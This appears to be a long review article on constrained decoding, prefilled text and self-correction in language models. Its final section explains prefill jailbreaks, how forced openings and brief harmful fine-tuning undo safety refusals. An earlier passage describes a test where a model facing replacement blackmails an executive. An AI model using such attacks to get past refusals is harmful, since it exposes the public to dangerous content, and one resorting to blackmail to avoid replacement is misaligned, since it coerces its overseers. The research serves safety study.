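Accuracy tests also miss changes in answers that are neither right nor wrong. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used questions such as "Name a tree", first in prose and then in a data format. The average surprisal of the answers, a measure of how unusual they are, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. The change was clear in only six of the 44 models individually, and all six moved towards the most common answers.

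## Why can structure hurt reasoning, and when does it help?

A required format hurts reasoning most when it leaves the model no room to reason before answering. An elaborate format can also hurt, as can a mask that blocks the model's most likely wording partway through. Masking helps when an answer must be valid to be correct, as in code and formal logic, provided the grammar accepts the valid answers the model tends to write.

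### Answers without working

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token because it has a fixed number of layers. To work through more steps, the model has to write more tokens and use them as input. A grammar that accepts only a final answer prevents this.

*Draft-Conditioned Constrained Decoding for Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026), an earlier version of the paper with the algebra example, gives this question from GSM8K. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. How much does she make per day?

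With an answer-first schema, the output starts with `{"answer": "` and the number comes next. The model has to take 7 from 16 and double the result without writing anything down. If it forgets the baking and writes 26, any steps it adds afterwards come too late. A reasoning-first schema has the same fields in the other order:

`{"steps": ["3 + 4 = 7", "16 - 7 = 9", "9 * 2 = 18"], "answer": "18"}`

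Now each calculation is small, and the model only has to copy the 18 at the end. A mask can enforce either schema equally well.

In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point using TC0, a class of problems that a certain kind of circuit can solve. Each gate in the circuit checks whether enough of its inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow with the length of the input, but no faster than a polynomial. The depth, the longest chain of gates from input to output, must stay the same for inputs of any length. Such a circuit can perform many operations at once but only a fixed number one after another.

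Earlier research showed that a TC0 circuit can reproduce one step of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Banerjee and colleagues apply this result to grammars with a finite set of valid outputs. Because such a grammar has a longest valid output, there is a fixed limit on how many steps the model can take, and the whole computation stays within TC0.

Deciding whether a route exists from one point to another in a network of one-way links is probably outside TC0. It is among the hardest problems in another class, NL. If the grammar allows only "yes" or "no", no transformer can answer correctly for every network unless TC0 and NL are the same class, which theorists widely doubt. Some transformer can solve the problem if it can write out its working, because it can then carry out one step of an algorithm per token. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that a grammar can restore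 this ability by allowing reasoning before the answer.

The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a single deterministic output for each input, and numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It doesn't cover a schema with an unlimited free-text field, which has infinitely many valid outputs. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so it can't be used to predict how a particular model will do on the duck question. The limit comes from the short output rather than the mask, so a prompt that made the model answer in one word would have the same effect.

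The tests by Banerjee and colleagues fit this. Nine models had to write formulas for word problems from GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with variables in place of numbers. When the models gave only answers, masked output scored between 1 point below and 5 points above unmasked output. Letting the unmasked models reason freely raised their scores by up to 9 points.

The loss can be much larger on hard problems. In *Capacity, Not Format*, Hengxin Fan tested GPT-4o on 100 problems from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. It scored 56% with freeform responses, 17% when the prompt asked for JSON with only an answer, and 59% when the JSON also had a field for reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 lost almost nothing with the answer-only prompt, perhaps because no mask prevented them from working out the problem before writing the JSON. Forcing GPT-4o-mini to call a tool, which left it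 almost no room to reason, cut its score from 60% to 10%.

### Competition between the format and the task

Fan also found losses with formats that include plenty of reasoning. He attributes these losses to the model having to keep track of brackets, quotation marks and fields, which competes with the task for its limited capacity. The experiment used format instructions, not grammar masks.

Fan compared three prompts on the same problems. The first was a short instruction to think step by step. The second was a detailed instruction to give the known values, an approach, checked steps and an answer in set JSON fields. The third was a detailed prose instruction to give the same content without a required format. The table shows average scores.

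| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | – | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

On the easier GSM8K problems, JSON changed no model's score by more than 4 points.

Most of Haiku's loss came from a token limit. Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and 49% of Haiku's JSON replies reached the limit before they were complete. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Haiku scored 84.0%, less than 5 points below its freeform score. This helps explain why Haiku did so badly in Fan's test even though it was the most stable model in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

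GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for competition. None of its replies reached the limit, and raising the limit lifted its JSON score only from 34% to 36%. The score also fell as the schema grew, from 58% with one reasoning field to 47% with structured steps and 36% with the full schema. But the larger schemas also had longer prompts and more fields to fill in, and the experiment didn't measure capacity directly. The model may instead have been trained on less mathematics in that layout.

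Fan concludes that strong models have enough spare capacity to avoid the loss, but this is uncertain. Sonnet scored 93% on his first full-schema test, but 60% and 63% when he repeated it. He attributes the drop to a change in the service, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON on 133 competition problems, but the difference could be due to chance.

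### An early wrong turn

A mask can cause another kind of error by blocking a token after the model has started on an approach. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) gives a TypeScript example in which the task is to count the even and odd palindromes up to a given number. Without the mask, the model writes a loop that calls a function, `isPalindrome`, and defines that function further down, which is valid TypeScript.

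But the masking software doesn't support calls to functions that the program defines later. Once the model has written `is`, the mask blocks "Palindrome", and the model completes the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that checks whether a value is not a number. It then writes a helper function, `isN`, that is never used. The program compiles but gives the wrong answer. In other cases, the model repeats the same text until it runs out of time or tokens.

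The `matrix_power` error that Li and colleagues found has the same form. Correcting the mask's skew could fix that error because the grammar allowed the correct name, but it can't restore `isPalindrome`, which the grammar excludes.

Reddy and colleagues propose a more general measure of the harm, the KL divergence of the masked output from the unmasked model, which they call the "projection tax". It grows when the mask removes probable tokens, and they argue that a high tax pushes the model towards wrong answers. They also prove that, if invalid answers count as wrong, masking cannot change accuracy by more than the square root of half the average tax. An average tax of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points.

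This limit is of little use for ordinary JSON, because forcing a single opening brace with a 10% probability under the model adds 2.3 nats, which puts the limit above 100 points. A low tax guarantees that masking does little harm, but masking can also do little harm when the tax is high.

### Reasoning first, then the mask

All these explanations suggest letting the model reason freely and applying the mask only to the text that software has to read. CRANE, a method by Banerjee and colleagues, turns the mask on when the model writes `<<` and off when it writes `>>`. The prompt includes examples so that the model learns to put its formulas between these delimiters.

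On GSM-Symbolic, CRANE scored 2 to 10 points higher than unmasked reasoning for all nine models. Part of the gain came from producing valid formulas, since 5 to 18% of the formulas from unmasked reasoning did not parse.

CRANE also constrains any formulas the model writes between delimiters during its reasoning. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) point out that CRANE's grammar for GSM-Symbolic has no `round()` function, so a model that needs to round a number may use `int()` instead, which cuts off the decimals. They report that their own method, In-Writing, improves on CRANE by up to 32%. That comparison is unreliable because they checked their own outputs by hand against corrected formulas but used CRANE's published scores.

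In-Writing leaves the mask off until the model tries to end its reply, then makes it add a JSON object with the answer, which takes only 5 to 20 more tokens. An earlier version also switched the mask on at the first `{`, which could cut the reasoning short, and its accuracy on GSM8K was more than 30% lower. With only the end-of-reply trigger, Llama 3 8B scored 77.9%, compared with 48.9% when a mask covered the whole output.

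For models with a separate reasoning stage, the decoder can start applying the mask at the marker that closes the reasoning. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes two ways this can fail. If the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, it produces no answer. If it skips the reasoning stage, the closing marker never appears, so the whole answer is unmasked. To prevent the second failure, the decoder can restrict the first token to either the marker that opens the reasoning or a token that begins a valid answer.

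Reddy and colleagues call the model twice. It first writes a draft with no mask, then writes the structured answer under a mask with the draft in its context. The draft makes the required punctuation and the correct answer more probable before the mask applies. Lee and colleagues tested the same two-call remedy without the mask.

A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 15.2% on GSM8K without a draft and 39.0% when it drafted first. The schema already put the steps before the answer, so the low starting score can't be explained by the model having to answer first. Larger models usually gained less. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 86.4% to 95.2%.

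The second call's extra computation doesn't seem to fully explain the gain. Averaged over several models, a majority vote among 13 masked answers scored about 73% on GSM8K, while a single draft followed by a masked answer scored about 78%.

Free reasoning isn't always better than reasoning inside JSON. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B scored 78.4% on the last-letter task when a mask forced it to write JSON with a reasoning field, and 72.4% when it reasoned in prose and a larger model extracted the answer under a mask.

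Forcing the reasoning to begin with "Let's think step by step", which works like a prefill, usually helped on GSM8K and on competition problems from AIME 2026, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's AIME score by 6.6%.

### When masking raises accuracy

Masking can help more when an invalid answer is useless. In FOLIO, a test of logical parsing, models translate English statements into formal logic, and a theorem prover checks whether the conclusion follows. A single misplaced symbol can make the prover reject the whole translation.

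Banerjee and colleagues tested three models on 203 FOLIO problems. The grammar for the masked condition allowed reasoning inside comments, so the models could still work through a problem.

| Model | Unmasked reasoning | Mask throughout | CRANE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 18.7% | 28.1% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.9% | 37.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.0% | 39.4% | 46.3% |

Masking raised the share of Llama's translations that the prover could read from 57% to 86%. In tests by Reddy and colleagues, every model scored 0–1% on FOLIO with prompts alone, and the scores with masking were 15–23%. Without masking, these models evidently almost never produced a usable translation in the required notation.

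Masks were already useful for this kind of task with older models. In *Constrained Language Models Yield Few-Shot Semantic Parsers* (2021), GPT-3 had to turn requests into a fixed style of English that a program could read. It wrote "meeting whose label is important" without a mask and the required "meeting that is important" with one. *BenchCLAMP* (2022) found that masking improved results by an average of 2.7% when models had little training data for a task, and by less than 1% when they had plenty. Masking hurt results in some settings because the grammars came from the training examples and did not cover everything in the test.

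A mask can also enforce a known property of the answer, such as its length. On the last-letter task with four names, Nguyen and colleagues allowed only four-letter answers. Across this task and a version with eight names, adding the length rule improved accuracy by up to 17.4%, usually more than enforcing the format alone did. The rule helps because it excludes wrong answers, so it works only when something about the right answer can be inferred from the question.

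Biagiola and colleagues explain when masking helps by comparing three sets of programs: those the model is likely to write, those the mask allows and those that are valid in the target language. Ideally, the mask removes only invalid programs. If it also removes valid ones the model is likely to write, it pushes the model towards programs it would otherwise rarely write.

This happened often in the TypeScript tests. The masking software checked types as well as syntax but did not support some common features. Of the 4,231 compiling programs that Gemma-2-2B wrote without a mask, the software would have rejected 982, or 23%. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Qwen2.5-32B solved 82.3% without the mask and 72.3% with it. Each of the six models did worse with the mask in most or all settings tested.

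Further training to write programs that the mask accepts raised Qwen's masked score to 77.6%. That was still below its unmasked score, which hardly changed.

Biagiola and colleagues then tested TOML, a simple format for configuration files, because they could write a grammar that covered all of its syntax. They also made a version of the grammar that differed only in forbidding a space before the equals sign. The table shows how often the output exactly matched the reference file.

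| Model | No mask | Complete grammar | No space before "=" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 40.3% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B | 62.5% | 62.5% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the smallest model most, since about 40% of its unmasked files had errors. The largest model rarely made syntax errors, so it had little to gain. But forbidding one optional space made the largest model run out of time or tokens on 97% of its attempts. Forbidding comments had no such effect, probably because the task gave the models little reason to write any.

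The proof by Nguyen and colleagues doesn't cover `isPalindrome` or the space before the equals sign, because in both cases the mask excluded the valid version the model would normally write. Before deploying a grammar, developers can check for this by running it on correct outputs the model wrote without a mask and counting how many it rejects.

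## How does a model continue text that it did not write?

After a prefill, a model samples each token from its own next-token distribution given the text so far, so prefilling doesn't skew the output the way masking does. But the model treats the text as evidence about what kind of reply it is writing, even though someone else chose that text. Some models correct an opening that doesn't fit, depending on how long and plausible the opening is, where it appears, and how developers trained the model.

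### The opening as evidence

Suppose a model gives two kinds of reply to a prompt, a rare kind 1% of the time and a usual kind 99% of the time. A certain opening has a probability of 0.5 in the rare kind and 0.001 in the usual kind. If the model writes 100,000 replies freely, about 1,000 are of the rare kind, and 500 of those begin with the opening. The other 99,000 are of the usual kind, and 99 of those begin with it. So 500 of the 599 replies with this opening are of the rare kind, or about 83%. Bayes' rule gives the same result:

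P(rare | opening) = (0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

When a developer prefills the opening, the model also gives the rare kind of reply a probability of 83%, because it computes probabilities the same way whoever wrote the text. But the developer would have inserted the opening whichever kind of reply the model was going to give, so the opening isn't evidence of either kind. A model that treated the opening as imposed would keep the rare kind at 1% and nearly always continue as the usual kind of reply does after such an opening, perhaps by correcting it or changing direction. The same problem arises when a mask leaves only one allowed token.

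The size of the shift depends on how much more likely the opening is in one kind of reply than in the other, here 500 times. An opening that is equally unlikely in both kinds causes no shift. If the rare kind is improbable enough to begin with, it also remains improbable after the opening. Had it started at one in a million, the same opening would have raised it only to 0.05%.

Real models don't do this calculation explicitly, but their training rewards a similar result, because the beginning of an ordinary document is good evidence about the rest. For example, *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested models trained on a mixture of solutions that go straight through a problem and solutions that backtrack. Changing only the first token of the reasoning, to "Let" or "To" for instance, could greatly change its structure, length and accuracy on the same question.

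### Observing and intervening

A falling barometer is evidence of a storm only if nobody pushed the needle down. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) applies this distinction to models that continue their own output. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from records of an expert who knows where the prize is, so every box opened in the records contains the prize. When the model has to pick a box without that knowledge, it predicts a prize with certainty whichever box it picks, because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is. The correct probability is 1/2, since its choice carries no such information.

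The correct calculation treats the model's choice as an intervention, written do(a). If θ is the hidden fact, a the action and o the result, the two ways of updating are

Observed: P(θ | a, o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Imposed: P(θ | do(a), o) is proportional to P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The second leaves out P(a | θ), the probability of the action given the hidden fact. In the example with two kinds of reply, this factor raised 1% to 83%.

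Ortega and colleagues also simulated a slot machine with five arms. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the model treats its own pull of arm 3 as evidence, the pull multiplies the odds that arm 3, rather than any given other arm, is the best by 0.6/0.1, or 6. A loss multiplies those odds by 0.25/0.75, or 1/3, so even a losing pull doubles them overall. In one run of 20 rounds, the model pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times, although arm 1 was the best. When the calculation treated pulls as interventions, the model tried more arms and ended up mostly on arm 1 in all three runs.

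Ortega and colleagues treat the model's own sampled tokens as interventions and text from a user as a real observation. Applying the idea to prefills is an extension, because a developer chose the text even though it appears where the model's own output would be. The idea doesn't fit prefills perfectly, since a prefill can carry real information about what the developer wants. For example, an opening brace is good evidence that the developer wants JSON, and a model that ignored it would be less useful. Ortega and colleagues also point out that the two calculations give similar results when the rest of the context already determines the hidden fact.

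### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Before chat models existed, researchers worried about a related problem called "exposure bias", the harm that comes from training a model on text that people wrote and then having it continue its own. They feared that each error would take the model further from familiar text and cause more errors. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) found some loss of quality, but the loss did not grow with the length of the preceding text, and the models tended to recover.

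Later models recovered less well when they had already given an answer. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether 9677 is prime. Both models began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, and when that answer was wrong, they then justified it. GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the false explanation that it equals 13 × 745. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

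When asked about their false justifications separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of these errors. The models chose the first token themselves, but the wrong answer affected the following text in the same way a prefilled one would.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total of numbers looked up in a list, one per turn. They replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They counted a new answer as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

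Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. It also fell somewhat with an error-free history, so context length explains only part of the decline. Errors in the history affected larger models no less than smaller ones, but they did not affect models with a reasoning stage.

### Errors in the model's own turn

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether it matters whose turn an error appears in. If the user's message asks for 1 + 1 and adds "The answer is 3", the model corrects it. If the same sentence is a prefill in the model's own turn, the model may simply stop there. Tsui defines the "self-correction blind spot" as

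1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn).

Across 14 open-weight models without a reasoning stage, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. With a blind spot of that size, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's turn would recover from only about 28% of the same errors in its own turn. The errors ranged from mistakes in trivial sums to faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

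The design changes both who appears to have made the error and whether the model starts a new reply. The model starts one after an error in the user's turn, but an error in its own turn may look like the end of a finished reply. Other experiments suggest that attribution matters by itself. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that a model tends to stick to an earlier answer shown as its own, but not to one attributed to another model. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical output attributed to other models.

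The 64.5% also overstates how often, in normal use, models miss errors they could have fixed. When Tsui moved models' own uncorrected errors to the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models probably could not have fixed many of the rest in either position. For prefills, the 64.5% is more relevant, because there too someone else supplies the text.

### Forcing the word "Wait"

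Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. The table shows how often models reached the right answer after an error in their own turn.

| Model | Error only | Error and "Wait" | Version with a reasoning stage, error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| Phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
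| Qwen3-32B | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

The added word is itself a prefill, and it probably works for the same reason that the error does harm. People who write "Wait" in the middle of an explanation are often about to correct something. In the example with two kinds of reply, the odds after the opening were 500 to 99 in favour of the rare kind. If "Wait" were ten times as likely to come next in the usual kind as in the rare kind, adding it would change the odds to 500 to 990 and lower the probability of the rare kind from 83% to 34%.

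Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five common instruction-training datasets, the typical example contains no words such as "Wait" or "However", while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples from reasoning models reduced its blind spot by 76%.

"Wait" helps much less after a long stretch of bad reasoning. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unhelpful text at the start of models' reasoning and sometimes added "But wait, let me think again." When the unhelpful text was reasoning that led to a wrong answer, adding this sentence raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. Instructing the models in the prompt to look for mistakes had almost no effect.

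The researchers read 30 failures of a 70-billion-parameter model whose reasoning began with text taken from an unrelated question. In 29 of them, the model stopped to check itself at some point, but it checked only its current line of reasoning and did not detect that it was solving the wrong problem.

### Hand-written and resampled reasoning

Researchers often edit a model's reasoning to find out which parts affect the outcome. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* that such edits can give a misleading answer. They call an insertion "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and "off-policy" if not.

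The researchers' main test used a fictional office in which a model about to be replaced can blackmail an executive. They inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences came from human writers, other models, or the same model in other contexts. To get on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write many possible next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

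Off-policy sentences changed the blackmail rate very little. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Judging by the text immediately around each sentence, the model ignored 24.5% of the hand-written sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones.

This seems to conflict with the idea that a model treats any text in its turn as evidence, but the ratio of probabilities may explain it. A hand-written sentence that fits badly is unlikely whether or not the model is heading towards blackmail, so it is weak evidence for either outcome. A simpler possibility is that the resampled sentences contained more specific plans, since the researchers matched meanings only by a similarity score.

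Hand-written text can still have a large effect if the model has no chance to recover. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a sentence that began "Wait, I should double-check this" and then favoured the agent's second-choice action. When the agent had to choose at once, its preference moved towards that action. A neutral sentence of similar form did not have the same effect, so the content mattered more than the interruption. Models may not report such influence. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that models failed to mention inserted reasoning in over 90% of the cases with extreme hints.

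### When models recover

Tests of how well models recover from corrupted reasoning have produced very different results, largely because the inserted text and its position differed between tests. All three studies in this table used open-weight models with a reasoning stage. The first two are *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) and *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025).

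| Study | Inserted text | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | Usually one altered step | 10–90% of the way through the model's own correct reasoning | Near-complete recovery in most cases |
| Li and Goyal | First fifth of the model's reasoning on another question | 0–80% of the way through | 74.9% recovery in mathematics, 59.1% in code |
| Yang and colleagues | Rambling, irrelevant or wrong reasoning, up to full length | The very start | Accuracy down by as much as 92% |

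The position of the inserted text explains part of the difference. Li and Goyal found that a distraction did the most harm when it came before the model had written anything, which is where a prefill normally goes. When they kept the model's own first paragraph, which usually restates the question, recovery rose above 83.5% for all but two of the 15 models.

Longer insertions can do more harm because each sentence adds evidence. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer and collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the prompt and prefilled the first part of that reasoning. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. Usually, no single sentence caused the change. The prefilled reasoning was highly plausible because the same model had written it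 for almost the same prompt.

Even a short wrong start can lower a model's accuracy if it is plausible. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) prefilled the first 15% of wrong solutions to competition problems, and accuracy fell by up to 27.5%. Adding "wait" or "however" did not help the models recover. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which later reasoning supports an early error. It found that deleting the text from the error onwards and letting the model restart there worked better than adding such words.

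The style of the text can matter even when its content is correct. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase a model's partial reasoning, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change they tested, including adding false facts or random characters. The paraphrases had removed most expressions of doubt. The models continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of sentences instead of the normal 15.3%, and most wrote shorter reasoning.

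Adding "Wait" helped most after the start of an unrelated line of reasoning, by 20.5 percentage points when the insertion came early. It made almost no difference after a correct step from another model.

Recovery also takes extra computation. When von Recum and colleagues inserted a paragraph from Wikipedia, the models' reasoning became 53% to 665% longer.

Stronger models do not reliably recover better. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest mathematics scores of the 15 models Li and Goyal tested but recovered 33.4% of the time, while Qwen3-1.7B recovered 98.4%. Yang and colleagues found that after a short irrelevant opening, their smallest model was 1.3 times as accurate as their largest. Larger models generally did better in tests by von Recum and colleagues, but one very small model accounted for most of the difference.

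Models do not always follow a good opening. Li and Goyal also prefilled correct but incomplete reasoning from stronger models on problems that the tested models could rarely solve. In mathematics, no tested model solved more than 9.2% of the problems that all of them found hard, even with this prefilled reasoning. Sometimes the prefilled text already contained the right answer, but the model rejected it.

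Training seems to explain much of the variation. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct solutions written by three larger ones. The models that learned from AM-Thinking-32B recovered less often than the others, although their training examples contained no wrong answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the models for correctly solving problems themselves, removed this difference. One likely reason is that it rewards a model for recovering from its own mistakes.

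Training on artificial mistakes has been less successful. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that models learned to correct the kinds of errors researchers had inserted, but not the errors the models tended to make themselves.

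## Why does a forced opening weaken refusals?

Safety training mostly changes how a model begins its reply to a harmful request. If a prefill supplies a different beginning, the model continues much as it would have without that training, and often answers a request it would otherwise refuse. A prefill is enough for this attack, without a mask or a format instruction.

### How often prefill attacks succeed

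In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 23 types of prefill with five versions each. A type counted as successful on a request if at least one of its five versions led to an answer that two automated judges both rated as strongly helpful for the harmful purpose. The judges saw the answer but not the prefill.

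Struppek and colleagues compared the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer under attack, across six leading models and 23 types of forced opening. The most effective type for each model succeeded on 74% to over 90% of requests with five of the models, and on about 32% with the sixth, Qwen3-Next Thinking. An attacker who could try all 23 types would have succeeded on nearly every request with most models, and on 75% with Qwen3-Next Thinking.

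These figures are for a persistent attacker who knows which type works best on each model. The most effective type overall averaged 74% across the six models, and some types rarely worked. Persistence alone can succeed. When Struppek and colleagues sent DeepSeek-R1 each request 115 times without a prefill, it gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. But the best type succeeded on more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the models that refused most reliably without a prefill.

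Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family, and in one family they were more vulnerable.

Refusals dropped similarly in two other tests. In *J-Anchor*, attacks on three newer models with 4 to 8 billion parameters succeeded 0–10% of the time without a prefill, 54–89% with a short one, and 83–94% with 500 forced tokens. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) included a closed model, Claude Sonnet 4, which refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 forced tokens. They looked for phrases such as "I cannot" in the next 50 tokens, so they would have missed a refusal that came later or used other words.

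Some reasoning models resisted better. Besides Qwen3-Next Thinking, one other model rejected most requests when the prefill was in its reasoning stage, usually after briefly explaining why the request was not allowed. Prefills written for these models still raised attack success rates considerably. Most other reasoning models produced the harmful content in their reasoning stage, then often refused in the visible answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks because the reasoning usually contained well-organised instructions, which anyone running an open-weight model can read.

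A prefill can also make a model less capable. One model normally solved 96.2% of the problems in MATH-500, but when its reasoning stage was left empty, almost every type of prefill lowered its score by 10 to 54 percentage points. The two Qwen3-Next models could still reason as usual, and most types of prefill lowered their scores little or not at all.

That loss may not matter much for harmful requests that depend on facts rather than reasoning, as most of the 179 did. Struppek and colleagues did not test highly technical requests or check whether the harmful answers were correct.

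### Refusals that depend on their first words

Because a model treats its opening as evidence about the rest of the reply, an opening can outweigh even a very strong tendency to refuse. Suppose that safety training has made a model comply with a certain request only once in 10,000 replies. Suppose also that a particular opening has a probability of 0.1 in a compliant reply and of one in ten million in a refusal. After that opening, the odds of compliance to refusal are

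(0.0001 × 0.1) : (0.9999 × 0.0000001), or about 100 to 1.

Even if training made compliance ten times rarer, the odds would still favor it 10 to 1. To protect the model, training would also have to change what it writes after a forced opening.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training changed the behaviour of the models of the time mainly over the first few output tokens. They called this problem shallow alignment.

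In their first experiment, Qi and colleagues gave base models 330 harmful requests and forced the replies to begin like a refusal. The table shows the share of replies that GPT-4 judged harmful.

| Base model | No forced opening | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |

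Without any prefill, the safety-trained versions of these models gave harmful replies to 0% and 2.1% of the requests. A few forced words made the base models look almost as safe as the trained ones. Base models have seen many refusals in their training text, so they can continue one. Safety training could get the same result just by making those first words likely.

To find out whether it does, Qi and colleagues took harmful answers that a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with its safety training undone, had written to the same 330 requests. At each token of these answers, they measured the KL divergence between the next-token distributions of the safety-trained model and its base model. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

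The earlier part of each harmful answer acts as a prefill for the rest, so a low divergence at a late token means the safety-trained model continues a half-written harmful answer much as its base model would. When Qi and colleagues had the models continue from longer and longer pieces of these answers, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50%.

Further training can also undo a model's tendency to open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. The training changed the probabilities of the first few tokens more than those of later tokens.

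Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the reply to about 0.5 later. Training still changed the model's later predictions, but by less. The tokens that the base model favoured more than the trained model were mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Because KL divergence includes changes unrelated to safety, it can't show on its own how much of the change at any position makes the model safer.

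### Why training has little effect after the first words

Qi and colleagues suggested why each of the two main kinds of safety training leaves a model vulnerable to a forced opening. In supervised training, the model imitates example answers, and people don't naturally write an example that begins to help with a harmful request and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a reward or penalty for its own answers. Once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it is almost never penalised for continuing one.

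Two papers from 2026 give mathematical arguments for this. Using different assumptions, both conclude that the gradient, the signal used to adjust the model's parameters during training, fades once a refusal has begun.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) starts with how predictable a refusal is. Supervised training raises the probability p of each token in an example refusal by reducing −log p. The slope of −log p with respect to the model's score for the correct token is p − 1. If the base model gives the first token of the refusal a probability of 0.01 and a later token 0.99, the slopes are −0.99 and −0.01, so training pushes 99 times as hard on the first token.

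Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property "autoregressive consistency". It means that a base model becomes almost certain of each next token once a response is under way. For any small number ε, there is a position in the response after which

P(next token | request, response so far) > 1 − ε.

They assume this holds for both the refusals and the harmful answers in the training data. When a model is this certain, small changes to its scores barely change its probabilities. If C limits how strongly the scores depend on the parameters, the gradient of the later next-token probabilities is smaller than C√(2ε). Most of the training signal then comes from the early tokens. This applies to both supervised training and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

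One update based on these early tokens leaves the later ones almost as predictable as before, so the argument can be repeated for the next update. The proof also requires that the model's probabilities change smoothly as its parameters change, and that the updates are small enough. The bound then works out as

√(ε after training) ≤ √(ε before training) + αD,

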